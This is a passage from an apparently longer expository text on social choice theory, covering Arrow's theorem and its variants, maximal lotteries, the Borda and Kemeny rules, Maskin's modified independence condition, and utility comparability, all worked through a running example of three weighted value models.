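If we require only that the result have no cycles, not that it be transitive, a large enough supermajority works. Suppose the result ranks x above y only when sources with more than two thirds of the weight do, and treats all other pairs as ties. With three options, this can't produce a cycle. Every step in a cycle would need more than two thirds of the weight, but each source's ranking is transitive and so can agree with at most two of the three steps. Average support for the steps therefore can't exceed two thirds.

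The necessary threshold rises with the number of options, reaching 90 percent for ten. The combined strict preferences may also fail to be transitive. For example, three quarters of the weight can favour x over y, and three quarters y over z, while only half favours x over z. Some sources may still hold vetoes. If M1, M2 and M3 have weights of 5, 4 and 2, more than two thirds means at least 8 out of 11. That requires both M1 and M2 and makes M3 irrelevant, so the two-thirds rule is the same as the oligarchy of M1 and M2.

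Sen generalised the point in 1995, writing that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another even when transitivity is dropped", as long as we still require some regularity, such as the absence of cycles (quoted in Brandl and Brandt, 2017, *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*).

### Leaving pairs unranked

An ordering also has to compare every pair. In 1984 John Weymark studied rules whose results are fully transitive but may leave some pairs unranked, and he found oligarchies again. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, there is a group whose members prevail when they all agree. Whenever two of them disagree about a pair, the result leaves it unranked, whereas in Gibbard's case the pair is tied.

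If every source must have the same power, everyone is an oligarch, and the result ranks only the pairs on which no two sources disagree. In both versions of the running example, the models disagree on every pair, so the result ranks none of them. Agreement becomes less likely as sources are added. If strict rankings were random, three sources would agree on a given pair a quarter of the time, and ten would agree once in 512 times.

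A gap in the ordering is a defect if one option is better and the rule failed to identify it. But sometimes neither option may be better, and the two may not be tied either. Joseph Raz's example is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Many people who prefer neither would still prefer neither if law paid slightly more. If the two careers were equally good for them, the higher salary would make law the better choice, so the careers are not tied, and neither is better. A rule that ranked one career above the other, or declared a tie, would add a comparison that these people's values don't contain.

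She can also choose without a complete ranking. Sen has argued that she need only pick an option that no other available option beats, whereas in a cycle every option is beaten by another. The main danger comes from making several choices in a row. She might give up the better-paid law career for the clarinet, and later give up the clarinet for the worse-paid law career. She never takes an option she ranks below the one she has, but she ends up with a worse option than she started with. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down, although the ranking itself does not require it.

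This argument for accepting gaps is good when the sources are different values, but much weaker for the unanimity rule, which ignores weights. In the running example, the rule leaves B and C unranked because M3 ranks them differently, even though models with 9/11 of the weight agree on their order. If M3 is a rough model that its builder only half trusts, the gap reflects her doubts about the model, not any incomparability between B and C.

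### Overruling unanimity

Sen gave the best-known argument against the Pareto condition in 1970. Two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In option A Prude reads it, in option B Lewd reads it, and in option C nobody does. From best to worst, Lewd ranks the options A, B, C, because he would most enjoy making Prude read the book. Prude ranks them C, A, B, because he would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd.

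A liberal might hold that whether Lewd reads the book is Lewd's business, so his preference should decide between B and C, which puts B above C. By the same reasoning, Prude's preference should decide between A and C, which puts C above A. But both men prefer A to B, so the Pareto condition puts A above B, and the result is a cycle. Sen proved in general that no rule can accept every profile, avoid cycles, meet the Pareto condition and let each of at least two people decide the ranking of some pair of options.

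Sen concluded that respecting rights sometimes requires overruling a unanimous preference. Others have seen the preferences as the problem, since each man is meddling in the other's reading, and suggested that the rule need not cover such combinations of preferences. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, among others, have argued that Sen described rights wrongly. On one such view, my right to choose what I read gives me control over what I do but no special power over how society ranks the outcomes.

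The conflict can arise within one person who assigns certain questions to each of her values. Lewd and Prude have the rankings of M1 and M3 in the cyclic variant, so combining only those two models, and using M1 to rank B against C and M3 to rank A against C, would produce the same cycle. The conflict is easy to avoid with value models, because there is less reason for a model of one value to rank options outside its area than for a person to do so. If M1 covers only B and C, and M3 covers only A and C, neither model ranks A against B. The result is BCA, with no unanimous preference to overrule.

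Dropping the Pareto condition does little to escape Arrow's theorem itself. In 1972 Robert Wilson kept unrestricted domain, ordering and IIA, and replaced the Pareto condition with a much weaker one. For any x and y, at least one profile must lead to a result that ranks x at least as high as y. With three or more options, he showed, only three kinds of rule remain:

- the rule always ties everything;
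- some source is a dictator;
- some source is an inverse dictator, so that whenever it strictly prefers x to y, the result puts y above x.

If M1 is an inverse dictator, the running example gives CBA. So the Pareto condition in Arrow's theorem mainly excludes rules that nobody would want.

Wilson's weaker condition excludes a kind of rule people might want. A rule could always put C last and decide between A and B by majority. Because most of the ordering is fixed in advance, the rule can accept every profile, always return an ordering, meet IIA and have no dictator. It violates the Pareto condition because C stays last even if every source puts it first, and it violates Wilson's condition because no profile can raise C. The rule would suit someone who has decided that C is dishonest and that no combination of her other values could make up for it.

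### Returning a lottery

In a cycle, every option loses to some other option. But there is always a lottery over the options that does not lose on average. Germain Kreweras described such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984.

Define the *margin* of x over y as the weight of the sources that prefer x minus the weight of those that prefer y. In the cyclic variant, A has a margin of 3 over B (7 to 4), B has a margin of 7 over C (9 to 2), and C has a margin of 1 over A (6 to 5). A lottery is *maximal* if its expected margin against every option is at least zero. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery then has to satisfy three inequalities:

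- against A: c − 3b ≥ 0
- against B: 3a − 7c ≥ 0
- against C: 7b − a ≥ 0

The first means that c is at least 3b. The second means that a is at least 7c/3, and therefore at least 7b. The third means that a is at most 7b, so a must equal 7b and c must equal 3b. The probabilities add up to 1, so 11b = 1, and the lottery gives A a chance of 7/11, B 1/11 and C 3/11.

Suppose two players each name an option, and the player whose option loses pays the other the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing an option at random that doesn't lose money on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists. If no source reports ties, there is only one maximal lottery when the number of sources is odd or, if the sources have whole-number weights, when the total weight is odd.

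If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it with certainty, so it picks B in the original running example. If every source ranks one option below another, the lower option has no chance of being picked. Brandl and colleagues proved that, given some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with two further properties. First, if two groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the combined group may choose it too. Second, if an option comes in several variants that sit next to each other in every ranking, the other options keep their chances, and the variants divide that option's chance in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. No rule that selects options without assigning probabilities has both properties under the same conditions. The original proof treated a profile as a list of fractions of the voters, and *Consistent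 Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended it to finite numbers of voters. The extended proof still assumes an infinite supply of possible options, because other rules also meet the requirements when the supply is finite.

In their 2017 paper, Brandl and Brandt let both the sources and the result compare lotteries, and they don't require transitivity. Exactly one rule then satisfies IIA, the Pareto condition and equal treatment of the sources, although no rule could meet Arrow's conditions in his original setting. The lotteries this rule ranks highest are the maximal lotteries.

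This depends on the strong assumption that each source prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to return the option it ranks higher. M1 must therefore prefer a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to getting B for certain. If M1's scores for A, B and C are 100, 99 and 0, it must prefer the lottery even though the lottery is worth about 67 on average and B is worth 99. If sources instead compare lotteries by average utility, as standard decision theory recommends, a rule of this kind exists only when each source sorts the options into just two classes. The rule then amounts to approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins.

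A maximal lottery does not rank the options, though its probabilities are easy to misread as scores. In the cyclic variant, C is three times as likely to be chosen as B, although B beats C by 9 to 2 and has the highest Borda total. Each option's chance in this cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's chance is larger than B's because A beats B comfortably, while C only just beats A. If A became unavailable, the rule would pick B with certainty.

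Maximal lotteries can also still give a source a reason to misreport its ranking. Gibbard showed in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only method that removes every such reason and never chooses an option that all sources rank below the same alternative. Random dictatorship draws a source at random and takes its favourite, which in the cyclic variant gives A, B and C chances of 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11. But it can choose a minority's favourite even when there is a Condorcet winner.

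People are more likely to accept a lottery for small, recurring decisions. Brandl and colleagues suggest using one when coworkers choose where to have lunch, and concede that a lottery for the American presidency would be highly controversial. Computer scientists are more willing to use lotteries in automated systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies maximal lotteries to comparisons of AI agents, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes them for training language models.

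When the options can be mixed, a group can average them instead of drawing lots. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates with four proposals for dividing a national budget, three of which form a majority cycle. The maximal lottery gives those three weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Averaging the proposals with these weights puts 25 percent of the money into education and 30 percent into health. Brandl and Brandt admit that their assumptions leave out diminishing returns to spending and any interaction between departments. A donor could likewise divide her money among three charities in shares of 7/11, 1/11 and 3/11, but a person can usually accept only one of three job offers.

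## Using whole rankings: the Borda, Kemeny and related rules

Without IIA, a rule can accept every profile, always return an ordering, respect unanimity and have no dictator, as the Borda count with weights of 5, 4 and 2 does. But anyone choosing such a rule has to decide how third options should affect the comparison of two others, and the available rules differ on this.

### Three rules and three results

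*First-place counting*, or plurality rule, orders options by the total weight of the sources that rank them first. In the running example, A has 5, B has 4 and C has 2, so the result is ABC. As shown earlier, the Borda count gives BAC.

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed a third method, the *Kemeny rule*, in 1959. It scores whole rankings instead of single options. For each pair of options, a candidate ranking gets points equal to the total weight of the sources that order the pair the same way, and the ranking with the most points wins. The ranking BCA gets 6 points for putting B above A, 9 for B above C and 6 for C above A, for a total of 21 out of a possible 33.

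| Candidate ranking | Agreement, M3 ranks CBA | Agreement, M3 ranks CAB |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 19 | 21 |
| ACB | 12 | 14 |
| BAC | 20 | 18 |
| BCA | 21 | 19 |
| CAB | 13 | 15 |
| CBA | 14 | 12 |

So the three rules give three different rankings of the same options. In the cyclic variant, the Borda count still gives BAC, but the Kemeny rule gives ABC. No ranking can follow all three majorities in a cycle, and with three options the Kemeny rule overrides the narrowest, here C's win over A by 6 to 5. Nicolaus Tideman's *ranked pairs* rule of 1987 reaches the same result by accepting the majorities one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skipping any that would complete a cycle. With more than three options, the two rules can disagree.

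All three of the main rules break IIA. Suppose B moves to the bottom of every ranking in the original example, so that M1's ranking becomes ACB and the other two become CAB. Each model still ranks A and C in the same order as before, but A's Borda total rises from 10 to 16 and C's from 8 to 17, so C overtakes A. B used to lie between A and C in the rankings of both M1 and M3. Moving it halves A's lead in M1's ranking and C's lead in M3's, and A loses more because M1 has more weight than M3.

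First-place counting breaks IIA. If M3 moves C from top to bottom and reports BAC, B overtakes A with 6 first places to 5, although M3 ranks B above A both before and after the change. The Kemeny rule also breaks IIA, as the switch from the original example to the cyclic variant shows. M3 ranks C above A in both, and the other models' rankings don't change, but the combined ranking goes from C above A to A above C.

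### What happens to a majority winner

In the original example, B is the Condorcet winner, but first-place counting puts A on top, even though A loses to both B and C in pairwise comparisons. M3's ranking has C first, and would have B first without C. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a similar example based on the Republican primaries of 2016. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35 percent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25 percent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump has the most first places, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him.

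An option that a majority of sources rank first can lose under the Borda count. In another of Maskin's examples, 45 percent of voters rank the options xzy and 55 percent rank them yxz. With 3, 2 and 1 points for each place, every hundred voters give x 245 points, y 210 and z 145. The majority's favourite, y, loses to x because the other 45 percent of voters rank y last, while nobody ranks x last.

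The Borda count can't rank a Condorcet winner last. An option's total (with 2, 1 and 0 points) equals the sum of its support in its pairwise contests, and a Condorcet winner has more than half the weight in each, so its total is above average. By the same reasoning, an option that loses every contest, as A does, can't come first under Borda, although A comes first under first-place counting.

The Kemeny rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking places the winner lower, moving it to the top and leaving the other options in order changes only its comparisons with the options it passes. It beats each of them, so the agreement score goes up.

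This looks like a clear advantage for the Kemeny rule among voters, but the advantage is less clear when sources have unequal weights. If M1 had more than half the total weight, it would be a dictator under the Kemeny rule, as it would under pairwise majority. With weights of 6, 3 and 2 in the original example, the Kemeny result is ABC, but the Borda count still gives BAC, with 12 points for A, 14 for B and 7 for C.

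### The conditions that single out the Borda count

In 1974 the mathematician and economist Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only method of choosing winners that meets four conditions:

- neutrality: it treats all options alike;
- faithfulness: if there is only one source, that source's top option wins;
- consistency: if two separate groups of sources have some winners in common, those options are exactly the winners for the combined group;
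- cancellation: if the sources split evenly on every pair, all the options tie.

As Maskin reports, Young showed in 1975 that the only consistent rules that treat all sources alike and all options alike are *scoring rules*, which give an option a fixed number of points for each place. First-place counting is a scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place.

Cancellation then determines how many points each position is worth. With three options, let first place be worth 1, second place *s* and last place 0. Suppose one source ranks the options ABC and another ranks them CBA. The sources split evenly on every pair, so cancellation requires all three options to tie. A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2*s*, so *s* must be one half. Doubling the points gives 2, 1 and 0.

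Weights do not get in the way, because one can treat a model with weight 5 as five sources that report the same ranking.

### The conditions that single out the Kemeny rule

Young and Arthur Levenglick found a matching result for the Kemeny rule in 1978. Among rules that return a ranking, or several when there is a tie, the Kemeny rule is the only one that meets three conditions. First, it treats all options alike. Second, if two groups' results have any rankings in common, the combined group's result consists of exactly those rankings. Third, if a majority prefers x to y, no ranking in the result puts y *immediately* above x, and if the sources split evenly on two options that are neighbours in one of the result's rankings, swapping them must give another ranking in the result.

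The Borda count breaks the majority condition in the cyclic variant, where it puts B immediately above A although A beats B by 7 to 4. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB all satisfy that condition. Consistency between groups rules out other ways of choosing among these three.

This is consistency for whole rankings, though, and the Kemeny rule does not have Young's consistency for winners. Suppose one group has 15 sources, of which 6 rank the options ABC, 5 rank them BCA and 4 rank them CAB. The Kemeny ranking is ABC. In a second group of 9, 5 sources rank them ACB and 4 rank them CAB, and the Kemeny ranking is ACB. Both results put A first, but they order B and C differently, so consistency for whole rankings does not apply. In the combined group, C beats both A and B by 13 to 11, so the Kemeny rule puts C first.

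This might disturb someone who splits her values into professional and personal ones, because job A would rank first on each set separately, but job C would rank first on the two combined. With three or more options, she can't rule this out and also require that a Condorcet winner always come first, since no scoring rule guarantees that a Condorcet winner will.

### Kemeny's rule as an estimate of the truth

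Condorcet viewed votes as fallible judgments about a correct ranking. Young showed in 1988 that, on this view, the Kemeny rule returns the *maximum-likelihood estimate* of that ranking, which is the ranking that makes the observed judgments most probable.

The assumptions are that each source judges each pair correctly with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and that all the judgments are independent. If a candidate ranking agrees with *k* of *n* judgments, the probability of getting those judgments when it is the true ranking is

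p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Since *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, this increases with *k*. The ranking with the most agreement therefore has the greatest likelihood.

In the original running example, treating each unit of weight as a separate judge gives 33 judgments. BCA agrees with 21 of them and BAC with 20. If *p* is 0.6, the judgments are only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable under BCA as under BAC. If all six rankings were equally probable beforehand, BCA now has a probability of about 45 percent, so the best single guess at the ranking is more likely to be wrong than right.

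Someone who needs to pick only one option wants the one most likely to be best, which may not be the top of the most likely ranking. Young showed that when judges are only slightly better than chance, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner. In the cyclic variant, for example, the probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of ABC and ACB, and the probabilities for B and C are found the same way. When *p* is 0.6, A has a 55 percent chance of being best and B has a 39 percent chance. When *p* is 0.52, B leads A by 38 percent to 36. Condorcet's approach can therefore favour either Borda's rule or Kemeny's, depending on how reliable the judges are.

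Like the jury theorem, this approach assumes there is a right answer to estimate, and there may not be one when the models represent different values. A model with weight 5 is also rarely equivalent to five independent judges who agree. The calculation still works with one judge per model if each weight is proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for that model, but few people choose weights for their values that way. For example, if M3 were right 60 percent of the time, weights of 5, 4 and 2 would mean that M1 was right about 73 percent of the time and M2 about 69 percent.

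Computing a Kemeny ranking can be slow, whereas the Borda count needs only addition. Three options have 6 strict rankings to compare, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have more than two quintillion. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard even with only four sources. The difficulty comes from cycles in the pairwise majorities. If the majorities already form an ordering, that ordering is the Kemeny ranking and no search is needed. A computer can quickly check all 720 rankings of six job offers, but it can't check every ranking of a hundred systems in a benchmark.

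### What third options can reveal

Arrow had a deeper reason for IIA than the earlier arguments from observability and the dead candidate. In 1950 he suggested that rules violating IIA were attempts to compare different people's utilities, which he considered meaningless. Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021) traces this view to logical positivism, the philosophical movement that regarded statements as meaningful only if observation could verify them.

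The economist Clifford Hildreth replied in 1953 that any rule without a dictator already weighs one person's preferences against another's. If such weighing is illegitimate, no acceptable rule exists, and we don't need Arrow's theorem to prove it. This reply is convincing because even pairwise majority, which satisfies IIA, treats one person's preference for A over B as exactly cancelling another's for B over A.

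Pearce offers a positive argument against IIA. He imagines an observer who has to rank options on behalf of a group. She cares what each option would be like for each person, but learns only how people rank the options. As a Bayesian, she assigns probabilities to what she doesn't know and updates them as evidence comes in. Pearce assumes that she can order the options whatever rankings people report, respects unanimous preferences, and treats people alike. Her method therefore satisfies unrestricted domain, ordering and the Pareto condition, and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, it must violate IIA.

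Pearce concludes that rationality requires violating IIA, and he restates the theorem: "If you insist on throwing away critical ordinal information, bad things will happen." The mathematician Donald Saari had reached the same interpretation in 1995 using geometric methods. Pearce also answers the example of the dead candidate, arguing that if the winner of an election dies, voters' rankings of the survivors against the winner are still evidence about the survivors.

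The argument is valid, but as Pearce acknowledges, it rests almost entirely on Arrow's theorem. It shows that a coherent and impartial observer must use third options somewhere, but not what the positions of those options are evidence of. Amartya Sen had raised this problem in 1987. An option that lies between x and y may suggest a large gap between them, but a small gap can contain many options and a large one may contain none.

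The Judgment of Solomon, an example that Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, illustrates the difficulty. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon proposes to cut it in half. Each woman most wants to have the baby herself, but he gives it to the one who would rather see it go to her rival than have it cut. This violates IIA because his choice between the women depends on how they rank a third option, cutting the baby.

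The Borda count also uses their views on cutting the baby, but it gives the baby to the wrong woman. Suppose the first woman would give the baby up to save it, and the second would rather have it cut than let the first woman have it. Giving it to the first woman gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, and giving it to the second gets 1 + 2 = 3. The second woman ranks cutting the baby between having it and losing it, so the Borda count treats her preference for having it as stronger. Solomon could interpret her ranking correctly because he knew what the options were, but a rule that treats all options alike can't use that information.

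Third options can matter for fairness too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how they rank this allocation against one in which they swap baskets. Anyone who wants envy to count when comparing this allocation with another must therefore consider a third, the swap. Fleurbaey recommends weakening IIA so that the comparison of two options can also depend on which other options each person considers exactly as good as either of them.

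The argument that IIA discourages misreporting also has critics. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, reports that under every common rule he had studied, the option with the greatest total utility won more often in his models when people voted strategically than when they voted honestly. Strategic votes tended to go to broadly popular options. If he is right, preventing misreports is a weaker reason for IIA than it seems, at least for those who, unlike Arrow, accept total utility as the standard.

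### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin thinks the best argument for IIA is that it prevents vote splitting, as when C's presence keeps B from first place in the running example. But he argues that a weaker condition, *modified IIA*, is enough. It requires the result for x and y to be the same in two profiles if each source ranks x and y in the same order in both *and* has the same number of options between them.

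This still rules out first-place counting. When M3 switches from CBA to BAC, B stays immediately above A, so the result for A and B must not change, but under first-place counting it does. It also rules out the Kemeny rule. If M2 switches from BCA to CAB in the cyclic variant, C stays immediately above A, but the Kemeny result changes from ABC to CAB, which reverses A and C. The Borda count passes, because the difference between two options' points in a ranking depends only on how many places separate them.

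Maskin justifies the condition with an argument about probability. Suppose an observer knows nothing that distinguishes the three options, so any pattern of utilities is as probable as the same pattern with the options swapped. Then the expected gap in utility between x and y is larger if z is ranked between them than if it isn't. For instance, if the three utilities are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, they average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in order of preference. The average gap between top and bottom is then twice the average gap between neighbours, as in the Borda count.

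With other distributions the steps are unequal. If high utilities are rare, the average gap between the top and middle options may be larger than the one between the middle and bottom options. With an exponential distribution it is twice as large, so points of 3, 1 and 0 would fit better. Modified IIA forbids a rule from using such information. Maskin defends this restriction by arguing that an observer who knows nothing about the distribution can't tell which gap is likely to be larger. He adds that people who adopt a rule well before they use it don't yet know what the options will be.

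Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA, unrestricted domain, versions of May's three conditions for more than two options, a continuity condition, and *ranking consistency*. Ranking consistency requires that if several groups all get the same strict ranking, its top option also comes first for the combined group. This is much weaker than Young's consistency, and nearly every rule in use satisfies it. The proof assumes that no source reports ties and that there are so many sources that only the proportion reporting each ranking matters.

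For profiles that contain only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the proof is short:

1. If a third of the sources hold each ranking, A and B must tie. Suppose instead that A came out above B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same profile with the rankings in different hands, so B must also be above C and, by renaming again, C above A. The result would be a cycle. Putting B above A leads to a cycle in the other direction.
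2. Sources with ABC or CAB put A immediately above B, while those with BCA put B two places above A. By modified IIA, only the share of sources with BCA can affect the result for A and B, so they tie whenever that share is one third.
3. By positive responsiveness, B comes out above A if the share is greater than one third, and below A if it is smaller.

In the cyclic variant, BCA has 4/11 of the weight, slightly more than a third, so B must be above A. Similar reasoning puts A above C, because ABC has more than a third, and B above C, because CAB has less. The result is BAC. This supports the Borda count's most doubtful result in the running example, that B ranks above A against the majority. Maskin's conditions together imply that one source putting B two places above A exactly offsets two that put A one place above B, though no single condition specifies this.

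When all six rankings are possible, the proof also needs ranking consistency. Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) constructs rules other than the Borda count that meet modified IIA and May's conditions for three options. One of these rules, which Maskin quotes, adds up the same differences in position as the Borda count but gives some of them slightly more weight, depending on how the sources are divided. It can disagree with the Borda count only when two options' totals are close.

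Maskin's argument is strongest for a constitution, which people adopt without knowing what they will vote on. It is weaker for a woman choosing among three job offers, A, B and C, because she knows what the options are. If B is almost the same job as A, she can tell that B's position between A and C is little evidence of how far A is ahead of C. She would do better to assess directly how strong each preference is than to infer it from the other jobs on her list.

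### Voting among moral theories

Some moral theories may rank acts without measuring how much better one is than another. A person who is unsure which theory is right then can't calculate an act's expected moral value. In 2016 William MacAskill proposed that she treat each theory as a voter, weighted by the probability she assigns to it. An act's score under a theory is the number of available acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. She multiplies each score by the theory's probability, adds the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total.

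This is a weighted Borda count. Suppose she has credences of 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11 in the moral theories M1, M2 and M3. In the original example, A scores −2/11, B scores 8/11 and C scores −6/11, so she should choose B. Following the theory she finds most probable, or choosing the act most likely to be best, would lead her to A. But either approach would give no weight to her credence of 6/11 in theories that rank A last.

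MacAskill rejected rules that always choose a Condorcet winner because, with enough options, they can violate a requirement he called *updating consistency*. Suppose someone should prefer act x to act y. If she then becomes more confident in a theory that ranks x above y, and lowers her other credences in proportion, she should still prefer x. The Borda count always meets this requirement because the added credence favors x.

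The philosopher Christian Tarsney made two objections in 2019. One is that the Borda count implicitly turns rankings into scores. In a theory that ranks three acts ABC without degrees of wrongness, the claim that C is twice as far below A as B is has no meaning, yet MacAskill's rule assigns scores as if the claim were true.

A defender could reply that the scores only count pairwise comparisons, so A gets more from the theory than B does because A beats two acts and B beats only one. The scores then no longer seem to measure wrongness, but the trade-off remains. In the cyclic variant, the rule lets a theory with 4/11 of her credence overrule theories with 7/11 on whether A is better than B, because that theory also ranks C between them. Hildreth's point helps MacAskill somewhat here, since any rule that lets several theories matter has to trade them off somehow. But IIA concerns whether a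 third act should affect the rate of that trade-off, and moral theories that only rank acts give no special reason to think it should.

Tarsney's other objection concerns how to count acts. Giving to a charity with the left hand and giving with the right could be one act or two, and dividing acts more finely changes their Borda scores. MacAskill tried to solve this by measuring how much of the space of possible acts each option takes up. Tarsney doubted that any natural measure would keep irrelevant details of a situation from affecting the result. (The problem of duplicates, which a later section covers, is wider than moral theories.)

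Tarsney preferred a rule based on pairwise majorities, the *McKelvey uncovered set*. Act X covers act Y if X beats Y, X beats every act that Y beats, and every act that beats X also beats Y. The rule permits any act that no other act covers. It permits only B in the original example, but in the cyclic variant, where the theories make the decision hard, it permits all three acts and so gives no guidance.

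### Combining views about whose life is better

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, consider a task where IIA has even less support. Philosophers who think that a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers have trouble explaining how Queen Victoria could be better off than a Roman slave, because each woman's preferences rank only outcomes for herself. In the 1950s, John Harsanyi tried to solve this with *extended preferences*, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. He thought that everyone's extended preferences would be fundamentally the same. If they differ, his solution requires a way to combine them.

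The legal scholar Matthew Adler suggested ranking one life at least as high as another only if everyone does. Greaves and Lederman object that this makes almost every pair of lives incomparable. If even one person regards education as bad, the rule cannot rank an educated life above an otherwise similar uneducated one.

They then prove that most other rules have the same defect. Their theorem does not require complete results, and it allows that some preferences may be irrational and so never occur. It keeps the Pareto condition, IIA, transitive strict rankings and equal treatment of people. Every person then has a veto on every comparison within any suitably varied set of lives. The proof relies on John Weymark's oligarchy theorem, from the last section, and on equal treatment, which means that if anyone is an oligarch, everyone is.

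Greaves and Lederman recommend that defenders of extended preferences give up IIA. The concern about misreporting is irrelevant here, because the question is what makes one life better than another, not how to reach a decision from people's reports. They find no other argument for IIA that applies.

But they advise against the Borda count. If an option's position in someone's ranking shows how good it is for that person, we could compare people directly, without extended preferences. The third-best situation on Victoria's list would be as good for her as the third-best on the slave's list would be for the slave. Fleurbaey's approach doesn't help either, because the rules that he and François Maniquet developed from it give special status to an equal division of goods, and no possible life has that status.

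Greaves and Lederman think a relative of the Kemeny rule is more promising. Their theorem doesn't rule out the Kemeny rule, because the rule violates IIA, and they see no reason to expect it to leave too many lives incomparable. But it uses only rankings and returns only a ranking, while they also want to say *how much* better off Victoria was. If people have extended preferences about gambles as well as sure outcomes, those preferences contain information about strength that the Kemeny rule ignores. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version that takes and returns utilities, but they don't have one, and they doubt for other reasons that extended preferences can explain well-being.

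## Using strength of preference: scales and comparability

In 1970 Amartya Sen set out a framework for rules that take utilities as input, like the one Greaves and Lederman hope to find. Each source supplies a *utility function*, which gives every option a number, and the rule turns the list of functions into an ordering of the options.

Numerical scores can imply more than the source meant. Suppose M1 scores A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0. Rewriting these as 100, 10 and 0 may change only the unit, like converting metres to centimetres, and the combined ordering shouldn't depend on that. Sen therefore required a rule to return the same result for any two profiles that carry the same information. Whether two profiles do so depends on the type of scale and on what we can compare between sources.

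### Scales and comparisons

The three most common types of scale differ in how much one may rescale the numbers without losing anything:

- On an *ordinal scale* only the order has meaning, so any change that keeps larger numbers larger is harmless.
- On an *interval scale* the relative size of differences has meaning too. One may multiply all the scores by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If M1's scores are on an interval scale, A's lead over B is nine times B's lead over C, and rewriting them as 13, 4 and 3 preserves this.
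- On a *ratio scale* zero also has meaning, so one may only multiply. Salaries are an example, since one can be twice another in any currency.

If each source can be rescaled separately, nothing can be compared between sources. If every source must undergo the same increasing transformation, *levels* are comparable, and we can say that M1 rates A higher than M2 rates C. If the sources have interval scales and must share a multiplier, *differences* are comparable, even if each has a different constant added. We can then say that M1 gains more from a move from B to A than M2 loses.

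### Why interval scales are not enough

Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when each source has an interval scale but nothing can be compared between sources. With three or more options, no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, even though the rule now receives information about strength of preference, which Arrow had excluded.

The proof shows that the rule can't use the extra information. Restated for utilities, IIA means that if no source changes its number for x or y between two profiles, the rule must order x and y the same way in both.

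In one profile, M1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.1. In another, it scores A at 1 and B at 0.9, which seems to express a much weaker preference. But if we divide M1's scores in the first profile by 9 and add 8/9, A stays at 1 and B rises to 0.9. An interval scale permits this rescaling, so the result must stay the same. M1's scores for A and B now match those in the second profile, so by IIA they must lead to the same result for A and B there. The difference between M1's scores in the two original profiles therefore cannot change the result for A and B, although A's lead is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

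Each source's scores can be rescaled separately, and a permitted rescaling can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. So the result for x and y depends only on how each source orders them, and Arrow's theorem applies. Strength of preference on an interval scale is meaningful only when at least three options are compared, but IIA requires the result for x and y to depend only on the scores of those two.

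Anyone who wants to use strength of preference must therefore either compare sources or give up IIA.

### What each comparison allows

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparing levels, differences or positions relative to zero is enough to make all of Arrow's conditions compatible. The table gives a rule for each case.

| What can be compared between sources | Rescaling that must not change the result | A rule that becomes possible |
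|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate one for each source | Only dictatorships |
| Levels | The same increasing function for all | Worst-off source first |
| Differences | The same multiplier for all, a separate constant for each | Weighted sum |
| Whether a score is above or below zero | A separate increasing function for each, leaving zero in place | Fewest sources below zero |
| Levels, differences and zero | The same multiplier for all | Sum of square roots |

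We can see how these rules differ by giving the three models scores that fit their original rankings and assuming for now that the scores are fully comparable.

| Model | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| M2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M3 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The weighted sum gives A 5, B 4.7 and C 4, so the result is ABC. Adding 10 to all of M1's scores would raise each total by 50 and change nothing, which is why this rule needs only comparable differences. It does need those, because multiplying M1's scores by 2 has the same effect as doubling its weight. Weights of 5, 4 and 2 mean little in a weighted sum until someone has fixed the units. (John Harsanyi's theorem, which the next section covers, is an argument for weighted sums that starts from preferences about gambles.)

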